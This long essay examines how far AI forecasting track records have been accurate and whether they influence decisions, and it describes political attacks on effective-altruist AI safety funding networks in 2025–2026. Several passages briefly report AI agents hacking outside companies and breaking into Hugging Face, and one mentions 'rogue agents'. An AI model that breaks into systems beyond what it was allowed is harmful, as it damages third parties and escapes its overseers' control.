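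Company leaders have mostly erred on the optimistic side. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about the end of radiology. Todd judges the leaders less harshly. He thinks that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18, which is a smaller error than most forecasters made by underestimating progress. Grading predictions only as hits or misses treats one that came true a year late the same as one that never came true. The ledger also records the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

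Vague wording lets graders disagree about the same events. The ledger marks Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own claim that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate. Both grades are defensible, so comparing Altman with Kokotajlo on these two items shows more about how the graders judge than about who forecast better.

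### From benchmarks to catastrophes and policies

A forecaster's record on AI benchmarks is mostly evidence of how well they predict the speed of AI progress. An official deciding whether a testing agency must be ready by 2027 or can wait until 2032 should give more weight to people who predicted the recent pace, and less to superforecasters than their general reputation suggests. Predicting the pace correctly doesn't show that someone is right about how dangerous the technology will be.

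Brier scores are little help in judging forecasts of human extinction, because people can score them only if humanity survives. If it survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 1 percent will score 0.0001 and the experts' 6 percent will score 0.0036, a difference too small to notice next to the errors on ordinary questions.

Scoring forecasts on nearer questions is a poor substitute for scoring long-range ones. In a later project the institute brought together 22 people, half very worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, though both gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance of arriving by then. The organisers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the disagreement, but expected even the best one to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. Both groups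 could therefore have excellent records on AI progress and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 250.

Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be wrong where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

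Forecasts about a policy's effects are also hard to score, because only one future happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious AI accident a 10 percent chance without a testing law and a 4 percent chance with one. If the law passes, the 10 percent forecast can't be scored, and a single year without an accident would barely test the 4 percent forecast. Advocates of a particular law need to be right about the difference between those numbers, and none of the records above tests that skill.

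### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems have quickly become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The strongest had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Tests on questions that have already closed can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may have seen the answer in its training data or in a search result. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), therefore warns against using such tests to claim that models match human forecasters.

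Live tournaments avoid the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with Metaculus's professional forecasters. A negative score means the humans won.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
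| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten human professionals still beat every AI system. Most AI forecasters are also much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July with its own test, ForecastBench. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in saying so. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has the opposite interest. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it complained that a February summary by the institute made superforecasters sound more confident of AI's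 success than the full report did.

It is unclear whether AI will become better than trained people at forecasting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform them on events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and people are already near that limit. Their prediction has held so far, since AI has only matched trained people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts a clear answer within two years.

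Even without further progress, AI makes good forecasts much cheaper. One system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7 percent chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. A team of people would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. An advocate or a legislator's office could now ask dozens of such questions in a day. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about the effects of a law are also conditional.

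Alexander also asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. They gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent. His movement is spending heavily to bring such a treaty about, and he remained hopeful. He decided the question was too different from those AI forecasters are known to answer well. He may be right, but people can make that objection to almost any forecast they don't like.

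## Experiments and case records: whether decision-makers use accurate forecasts

Accurate forecasters of AI progress can help only the officials who listen to them. An official could compare forecasters' scores before choosing an adviser, but their reputations are much easier to find. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political experts. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who received little public attention.

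When the experts Philip Tetlock studied were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time, he explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Such overconfident experts may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a listener who knew about their overconfidence could correct for it. But Tetlock also says that the pundits the media seek out are, on average, worse forecasters. A guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

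In Tetlock's book, experts who weighed both sides of a question tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in fame, so plenty of famous experts are careful thinkers. Tetlock suggests that overconfident experts may attract more attention because they are more quotable, and may also be more likely to seek it.

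Econlib (2005) published the objection that Tetlock made experts look worse than they would on ordinary questions by deliberately asking difficult and controversial ones. That is a good reason not to dismiss experts in general, but it doesn't explain why sought-after experts were more overconfident than obscure ones.

An official should probably treat fame as no evidence of skill at forecasting AI, or as slight evidence against it. Kokotajlo is a partial exception, because he became known largely for a forecast that held up. Many other prominent people in AI avoid giving checkable numbers. Tetlock explained at a conference in June 2026 that high-status forecasters who give explicit numbers can at best keep their status, and more often they risk losing it (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). It is safer for them to call something "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

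### Do officials act on evidence?

One of the best experiments on whether officials use a reliable source once they find one comes from Brazil, where mayors have a lot of power over local policy. It used research findings instead of forecasts, but in both cases someone is asking a politician to rely on a number.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented several trials in which such letters had worked. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

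Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who didn't know which towns had received invitations asked local officials whether their towns sent reminders. About 32 percent of the uninvited towns did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21 points. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitations produced only about four extra adopters per hundred mayors invited.

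In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues measured how much participants would pay to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they would pay about $36 worth of lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Participants moved their estimates towards the results and gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates. The attention to sample size is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that officials can respond to a sign of reliability when shown one, and a track record is another such sign.

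However, Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and politically harmless. They also can't rule out that recommending it without evidence would have worked as well. A good presentation would probably achieve less for an expensive and contested policy, such as creating an agency to test AI models.

American cities often failed to use evidence from their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested new or reworded messages to residents, usually letters or emails, such as one asking drivers to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped design the messages, but the cities kept using the tested idea after only 27 percent of the trials.

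| Type of trial | Trials the city acted on |
|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Trial created a new message | 6 of 52 (12%) |

Whether a city acted on a trial's results depended on whether it already had a routine for sending the message, and hardly at all on the strength of the evidence. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that 118 researchers and practitioners had expected cities to act on 11 percent of the failed trials and 47 percent of the clearly successful ones. People who produce evidence for a living seem to overestimate how much it guides others.

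The pattern also held for online messages, which are almost free to send, so cost doesn't explain it. It also appeared within individual cities, so differences between well-run and badly run cities can't fully explain it. However, the trials were not randomly divided into old and new messages, and a city may already send letters about the things it cares about most. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful ideas, the employees ranked support from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

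DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated a larger effect in towns that already sent reminders, although they note that another model could explain this. If the same is true of AI, forecasts should have the most effect on organisations that already have a decision scheduled. A company that regularly tests its models for dangerous abilities can use a forecast to decide when to test next. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has included informal forecasts of how much a model might improve between rounds of testing. A government without a testing agency would have to build one before it could use the same forecast.

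### Showing people AI timelines

Forecasts that AI might soon match humans did little to change public opinion in Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's experiment with 2,440 American adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Participants read forecasts with dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs. The dates had no meaningful effect on when people expected job losses or on their support for government responses such as retraining.

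A legislator's adviser might react differently, and so might a member of the public in 2026, when far more people have used capable AI. The survey was also about unemployment rather than catastrophe. It varied the date of the forecast, so it can't show whether the forecaster's record would have mattered. A direct test would be to give legislative staff the same forecast and tell a randomly chosen half how the forecaster's earlier predictions had scored. The test would be cheap, and its results would be useful to every group that now advertises its forecasting record to Congress.

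### Persuasion in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some indirect evidence on whether decision-makers use accurate forecasts, because it put superforecasters, who had good general forecasting records, in contact with subject experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers offered cash prizes and expected the two groups to converge on good predictions. Instead, according to Longterm Wiki, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, the superforecasters put it at 9 percent, and few participants changed their minds despite rewards for persuading others. The largest gap was over AI. Evidently neither group was willing to defer to the other, despite the superforecasters' success in earlier tournaments and the experts' knowledge of the subjects.

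One possible explanation was that people hadn't engaged seriously with the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its later project with a small group of worried experts and sceptics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither moved much towards the other, according to the report.

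The organisers also found that different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group. The sceptics thought AI could eventually do serious harm, but they mostly doubted that the worst could happen this century.

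Social ties may have contributed, since people may be slow to give up a view that their friends and colleagues share. According to the tournament's report, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The estimates may also have been partly guesses, which are hard to correct by argument. When the researchers changed how they asked members of the public about extinction, the typical answer fell from 5 percent to about one in 15 million, though experts are presumably less sensitive to wording.

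People change their views more easily when nobody argues the other side. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human control rose from 50 to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend, they answered immediately afterwards, and there was no comparison group. The change also does not show whether the new estimate is more accurate. Still, their estimate moved much more than those of informed opponents had after dozens of hours of debate.

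This suggests that an AI safety group's record of accurate forecasts won't persuade an adviser who already holds a firm view, but it may matter more to a legislator who is still undecided and has to choose between two people they don't know.

### Who read AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* has probably reached more people than any scored forecast of AI. Alexander, a co-author, wrote that almost a million people visited its website within weeks. By the end of 2025, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, estimated that more than 5 million people had read it, more than 20 million had watched videos about it and about 80 million had read about it in articles. The last figure probably includes many people who saw only a paragraph or two.

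The most prominent politician known to have read the scenario is Vice President JD Vance, who said so in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that emphasised faster development and fewer regulations. The plan also gave the government's testing centre more work, but there is no public evidence that the scenario influenced either part.

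Vice President Vance read the scenario, which gave its authors an unusual kind of access because they could present their case to him without a meeting. It is unclear whether the scenario influenced him, and any influence might have been in a direction the authors disliked. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal a leading American model and the two countries race each other, so a reader could easily conclude that the United States should hurry.

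Similar works suggest that the authors' record was not the main reason so many people read it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had no well-known forecasting record when he published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, but that essay also found a large audience. Superforecasters have longer records than Kokotajlo, but their probability tables don't attract millions of readers.

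A story was not enough by itself either. Kokotajlo's 2021 post was also a year-by-year narrative, and few people outside a small online community noticed it at the time. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute over its confidentiality terms, and had a popular blogger as a co-author and a well-designed website. These things changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Timing and the story probably brought most readers, while his forecasting record gave journalists and officials a reason not to dismiss the story as science fiction.

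Explanations may also be more useful to decision-makers than probabilities. The forecaster Michael Story recalls that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, found explanations of events more helpful than forecasts. A minister facing an outbreak needs to know how the virus spreads and what might stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. Similarly, a minister who hears that there is a 30 percent chance of automated AI research by 2028 still doesn't know what to do, but a description of how it might happen can show where a government could intervene.

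The drawback is that the television producers Tetlock described also wanted vivid, confident stories. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

In 2026, effective altruists argued over whether to fund forecasting. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argued that there were no clear examples of better decisions as a result. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. He contrasted forecasting with other causes, which could cite hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed. He thinks forecasting survives because it is fun and part of the movement's culture, and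 that funders paid for platforms and tools when they should have started with a decision that needed help.

The $100 million figure is a rough total from grant spreadsheets. A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that the centre had not received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it and earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone gave $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient has since closed that fund, but its other funds can still make forecasting grants.

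Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied at length under Abramovitch's post. He agreed with many of the criticisms and said the impact so far was far below what he had hoped for. But he also listed uses of the institute's work, some of which outsiders can check much more fully than others.

| Use that Rosenberg describes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| AI companies' policies for handling more dangerous models | Almost nothing, because the details are confidential |
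| Advice to senior US national security officials | No decision named |
| Talks and contacts with the Congressional Budget Office, the US testing centre and a British ministry | Few details, and no decision named |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report and RAND reports | The citations are public |
| Coefficient's call for proposals to build better AI benchmarks | The public announcement cites the tournament |

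The benchmark case is the best documented. The tournament's participants had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and Coefficient told the institute that this contributed to its decision to fund harder ones. However, Coefficient also funds the institute and already liked forecasting, so the case shows little about whether a sceptical official would respond. The government contacts show access to officials, and the citations show that report writers found the work useful, but ministers may never read the cited material in those reports.

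A grantmaker in the same discussion said that research on how hard it would be to make affordable cultured meat had plausibly moved millions of dollars towards better options, such as campaigns against cages. If so, forecasting deserves some credit for helping the hens that Abramovitch used as a contrast. Another participant doubted that the research had moved funders in the right direction.

Whether forecasting has changed decisions also depends on what counts as forecasting. Rosenberg points out that predictions about when powerful AI will arrive have affected many people's careers, and that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses them. Some of Abramovitch's critics asked why he didn't count *AI 2027*. If it counts, forecasting has clearly changed decisions, but the best-documented examples are decisions by funders and job-seekers who were already interested in AI safety. There is much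 less evidence that it has changed a government's decision.

### What would count as proof

Abramovitch may be asking for visible successes that even a worthwhile forecasting programme couldn't provide. Coefficient gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, by Manifund's count. If its entire $15.9 million forecasting budget had served only to improve those grants, it would have paid for itself by making them about 4 percent more effective. Nobody could detect an improvement that small in grants whose results are so hard to measure. The lack of visible successes is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than it would be against bed nets, though forecasters also can't claim credit for an improvement that nobody can detect.

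Researchers could get better evidence by asking decision-makers to write down their plans, then showing them the forecast and recording whether the plans change. This would distinguish forecasts that influence decisions from those that agree with existing plans, although people might change a plan to please the researchers. A stronger test would be to give forecasts to a random selection of similar offices, as Hjort and colleagues did with research findings. One participant in the dispute, who works on forecasts of research results, said they were planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in their field.

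A superforecaster and grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has made several grants for forecasting, suggested that such tests could miss much of the benefit. Few institutions would act differently on a 63 percent forecast than on a 65 percent one. The grantmaker thought the value comes mainly from the process, which makes people ask useful questions and state their disagreements precisely. If so, a forecaster's accuracy matters less than the field has assumed, and another method of structured discussion might work as well.

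Confidential successes are harder to judge. Rosenberg has good reasons for keeping clients' secrets, and what he does say is credible, but an organisation without much influence might sincerely give a similar account, because clients are polite and rarely explain what they would have done otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the institute has changed an important company decision. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance the institute would report confidential influence if it has, and a 60 percent chance if it hasn't. The report should raise the donor's estimate only from 50 to 60 percent, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

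A statement from the client about what it had planned and what it did instead would be much stronger evidence. If a client had a 50 percent chance of making such a statement when the forecast had influenced its decision, and a 5 percent chance when it hadn't, the statement would raise the same donor's estimate to about 91 percent. The statement wouldn't have to be public. An evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement, interview several clients and publish only a count of changed decisions. AI companies have also reportedly paid the institute for forecasts to use in safety planning, which is some evidence of influence. But a company may buy a forecast to reassure regulators rather than to guide its decisions.

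Forecasts could be confirmed to influence decisions and still make safety worse. One critic of Rosenberg's reply feared that superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk had weakened companies' safety policies. The institute answered that its work with companies had mostly concerned AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks, where superforecasters and specialists broadly agree. This reduces the concern, but the two groups could agree and both be wrong, as they were about the speed of AI progress. An evaluator would therefore need to check whether each decision changed and in which direction.

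## Political reactions: opposition to AI safety funding networks

Money, government posts and famous forecasts can attract opponents as well as allies. In 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that people in AI safety should pay more attention to this danger. The Trump administration has since attacked effective altruism by name, which provides some evidence on whether he was right.

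### Ngo's argument

Ngo's first premise is that the AI safety community tends to do things that increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire and fund people who already worry about AI. He doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody achieves much without some power. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members look for the largest effect, believe time is short, and concentrate on elites.

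The second premise is that people resist anyone who gains power, whatever that person's motives. Someone who seeks money and positions to prevent a catastrophe behaves much like someone who wants them for their own sake. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, so they look at who would end up with more power. Ngo's examples of this resistance include criticism of billionaire philanthropy and news stories that treat AI safety as a conspiracy.

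Third, Ngo expects these contests to get harder as AI becomes more important. Money and contacts gathered early may prove extremely valuable, but people who are very good at winning power will also start competing for control of AI.

He concludes that legitimacy and broad competence deserve more weight. Work that informs the public, or that stops anyone from gaining too much control over AI, looks less like a bid for power. And because evidence of danger will persuade many officials later, their ability to respond sensibly in a crisis matters more than whether they worry about AI now. A funder who agreed might prefer a capable sceptic in a key post to a less capable ally.

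In a later talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) adds that a movement this large has to check whether its influence does good. He argues that a bad AI regulation can do harm on a massive scale, whereas a failed start-up only goes bust. His main example is environmentalism, which he blames for causing climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he calls this claim controversial and asks listeners to take it at about 80 percent strength. He fears that AI safety advocates might centralise control of the technology and so make an AI takeover easier.

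### Replies to Ngo

Several readers answered that AI companies seek far more power than the people trying to restrain them. Ngo replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power. Readers also objected that he worked for OpenAI, which would probably benefit if safety advocates had less influence. He added a note about his job only after they pointed out the omission. His job is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Even if AI companies deserve more opposition than safety advocates do, the advocates still need to know what provokes it.

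Others doubted that the AI safety community seeks power more than groups such as the Sierra Club, an environmental organization. Ngo had no measurements to settle this, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, because opponents only have to notice that the community has power.

A more serious problem is that opponents may object to the policy itself rather than to its advocates' power. Environmental rules impose costs on polluters, who would fight them even if the campaigners were poor and unknown. If the same is true of AI rules, advocates who gave up money and posts would lose influence and still have nearly as many opponents.

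Some readers also denied that there was a single community to criticise. Lightcone, which built the *AI 2027* website, could not receive money from Open Philanthropy at the time. Ngo said that such divisions, like those between Protestant churches, seem large to members and small to everyone else.

### The 2023 reporting on fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the story in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Many of Politico's interviewees called this a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the fellows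 would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

The story had little visible effect on Horizon, which ran the main programme and kept placing fellows. But two years later the Washington Examiner repeated the charge, adding that Open Philanthropy had provided Horizon's first $2.9 million and that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had once sat on its advisory board.

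### The campaign of September 2026

In early 2026, months before the September campaign, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. This was the most serious official action against a company linked to effective altruism. Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, a commentary hostile to Hegseth, reports that he singled out effective altruism in his announcement. In an online discussion titled *Department of War*, one member of the movement saw the episode as a major loss, while another had "never been more proud" to belong.

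In September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for slower AI development after agents hacked outside companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been giving similar warnings. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a department under secretary, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations.

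About a week later, a memo by a Trump political adviser began circulating in the White House. The adviser claimed that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network, and pointed out that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had run a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists.

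No change in policy clearly followed the campaign against effective altruists. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the administration had already become more cautious in June, when it issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. The government's testing centre kept working through the autumn, and AI companies signed a White House accord in September that committed them to outside evaluation. Trump rejected an international slowdown, but he would probably have done so without the campaign.

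The attacks also don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini (2026) cites a Politico poll in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began. If it did, the hacking incidents and the company leaders' own warnings are at least as likely as the campaign to have caused it.

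Congress is now less likely to investigate AI safety funders, because Democrats will control both houses from January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups the inquiries that lawmakers have promised into ten categories. One covers the White House's ties to industry, and none is about effective altruism. Federal agencies could still act on their own.

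### Would less money have meant fewer attacks?

Press reports and campaign records document the attacks and what the attackers cited, but they can't show whether a movement with less money would have avoided attack. Between 2023 and 2026 the movement's spending on AI grew and the attacks became more serious, as Ngo would have predicted. But over those years AI also became much more capable and a president who wanted faster development took office, which could also explain why the attacks became more serious.

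The choice of target gives Ngo some support. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also called for a slowdown, but Trump's allies concentrated their attacks on Amodei, whose family and staff have many ties to effective altruism. If Trump's allies had objected only to the policy, they would have had as much reason to attack the others. However, Amodei had also fought with the Pentagon and was already the AI safety advocate they knew best, so his ties may have been a convenient thing to criticize rather than the reason for the attack.

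People with opposite aims dislike the same network, which also supports Ngo's case. The critics in 2023 wanted stricter rules for technology companies, while the officials in 2026 wanted fewer. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. But each group also had its own disagreement with the movement's priorities, so their opposition doesn't show whether they disliked its power or its goals.

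Much of the memo had little to do with money. It listed veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, which opponents could have mocked just as easily if the movement had been poor. Renaming Open Philanthropy as Coefficient Giving hasn't helped much either, because reporters and opponents still connect the organization with effective altruism. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage".

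### Was the funding hidden?

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong, since Open Philanthropy published its grants and the law allowed nonprofits to pay the fellows. In the same month, Matsakis (2023) looked at several other groups in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* and found that their openness varied.

| Group | Source of its money in 2023 | Could an outsider find out? |
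|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy, among others | Yes, from grant records |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance | Yes, but in two steps |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend | Yes, because he told a reporter |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Anonymous donors in technology and finance | No |

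The critics have a better case about money that passes through intermediaries, such as the donor-advised funds that hide the source of much of Horizon's funding. Public records also help only people who look for them, and a voter who meets a senator's AI adviser is unlikely to search a foundation's grant database. Almost everyone affected by a grant can therefore be unaware of it, even when it is fully disclosed.

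Some critics use disclosed funding as evidence of a secret plan. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that the letter and other events were part of a premeditated effort. The evidence includes election filings, job histories and the published donors of Encode, one of two nonprofits that supported the letter. These records show that the groups share donors and acquaintances, but not that they made a plan in advance. Groups with similar aims would have responded to the break-in at about the same time even without a plan.

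Critics can also make the AI safety funding network look larger by counting grants for other causes. The technology publication Pirate Wires reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. That is more than twice Manifund's figure of $566 million for AI safety, presumably because it includes causes such as global health.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

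Conflicts of interest are a stronger criticism than secrecy, and they will probably get worse. The gifts Anthropic and its employees have promised are in company shares, so their value depends on Anthropic's success. A charity that depends on these gifts has a financial reason to hope that its investigation of Anthropic finds nothing alarming.

Anthropic has recognised part of the problem. Transformer reports that the company's February 2026 safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit could therefore depend on money from Anthropic shareholders even if it owned no shares itself.

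Donors can affect research without giving instructions if they prefer to fund groups whose work makes their employer look responsible. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that, since a funder might sincerely think a pause is unachievable. Employees also sometimes fund their industry's critics, as some in the drug industry do. A fairer test would compare how often donors with and without shares in AI companies support groups that criticise those companies.

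Funders and charities have tried several remedies.

- **Giving shares away.** Coefficient has reportedly donated its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity. That removes its direct stake, but not the stakes of donors who give through it. If Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* is right, he and Cari Tuna also moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. They could no longer profit personally, but the vehicle would have more to give if Anthropic did well.
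- **Refusing company money.** The Astralis Foundation reportedly takes none from the major AI companies. Transformer nevertheless expected it to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, so much depends on whether the rule covers individuals.
- **Refusing employees' money too.** The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does this. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety and two other research nonprofits had no published policy on such gifts.

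Strict funding rules make a group more independent, but they may not protect it from political attacks. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) attacked groups for having donors close to Anthropic. The targets seem to have included Tarbell's journalism fellows. Tarbell had followed a strict rule about funding from companies and their employees, but a critic could still object to its other funders.

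Rules about individual gifts can't solve the field's overall dependence on AI wealth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies, and says the checks would be most needed then. That could be true if struggling companies cut their safety staff, though a crash might also slow the development of dangerous models.

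The planned donations are another source of political opposition. Donors who give shares can deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income and never pay tax on the gain. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, several members of Congress worry about the lost revenue, an objection they could raise whatever the donations funded.

### One campaign or many

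Leicht argues that the way AI safety money enters politics affects how much opposition it meets. If a few similar groups spend most of it, opponents have one easy target to raise money against, and enough hostile attention can offset the effect of a large campaign at a fraction of the cost. When one network endorses a candidate, its rival also has a reason to attack that candidate, both to keep the network's ally out of Congress and to win publicity. The fight over Alex Bores in New York followed this pattern.

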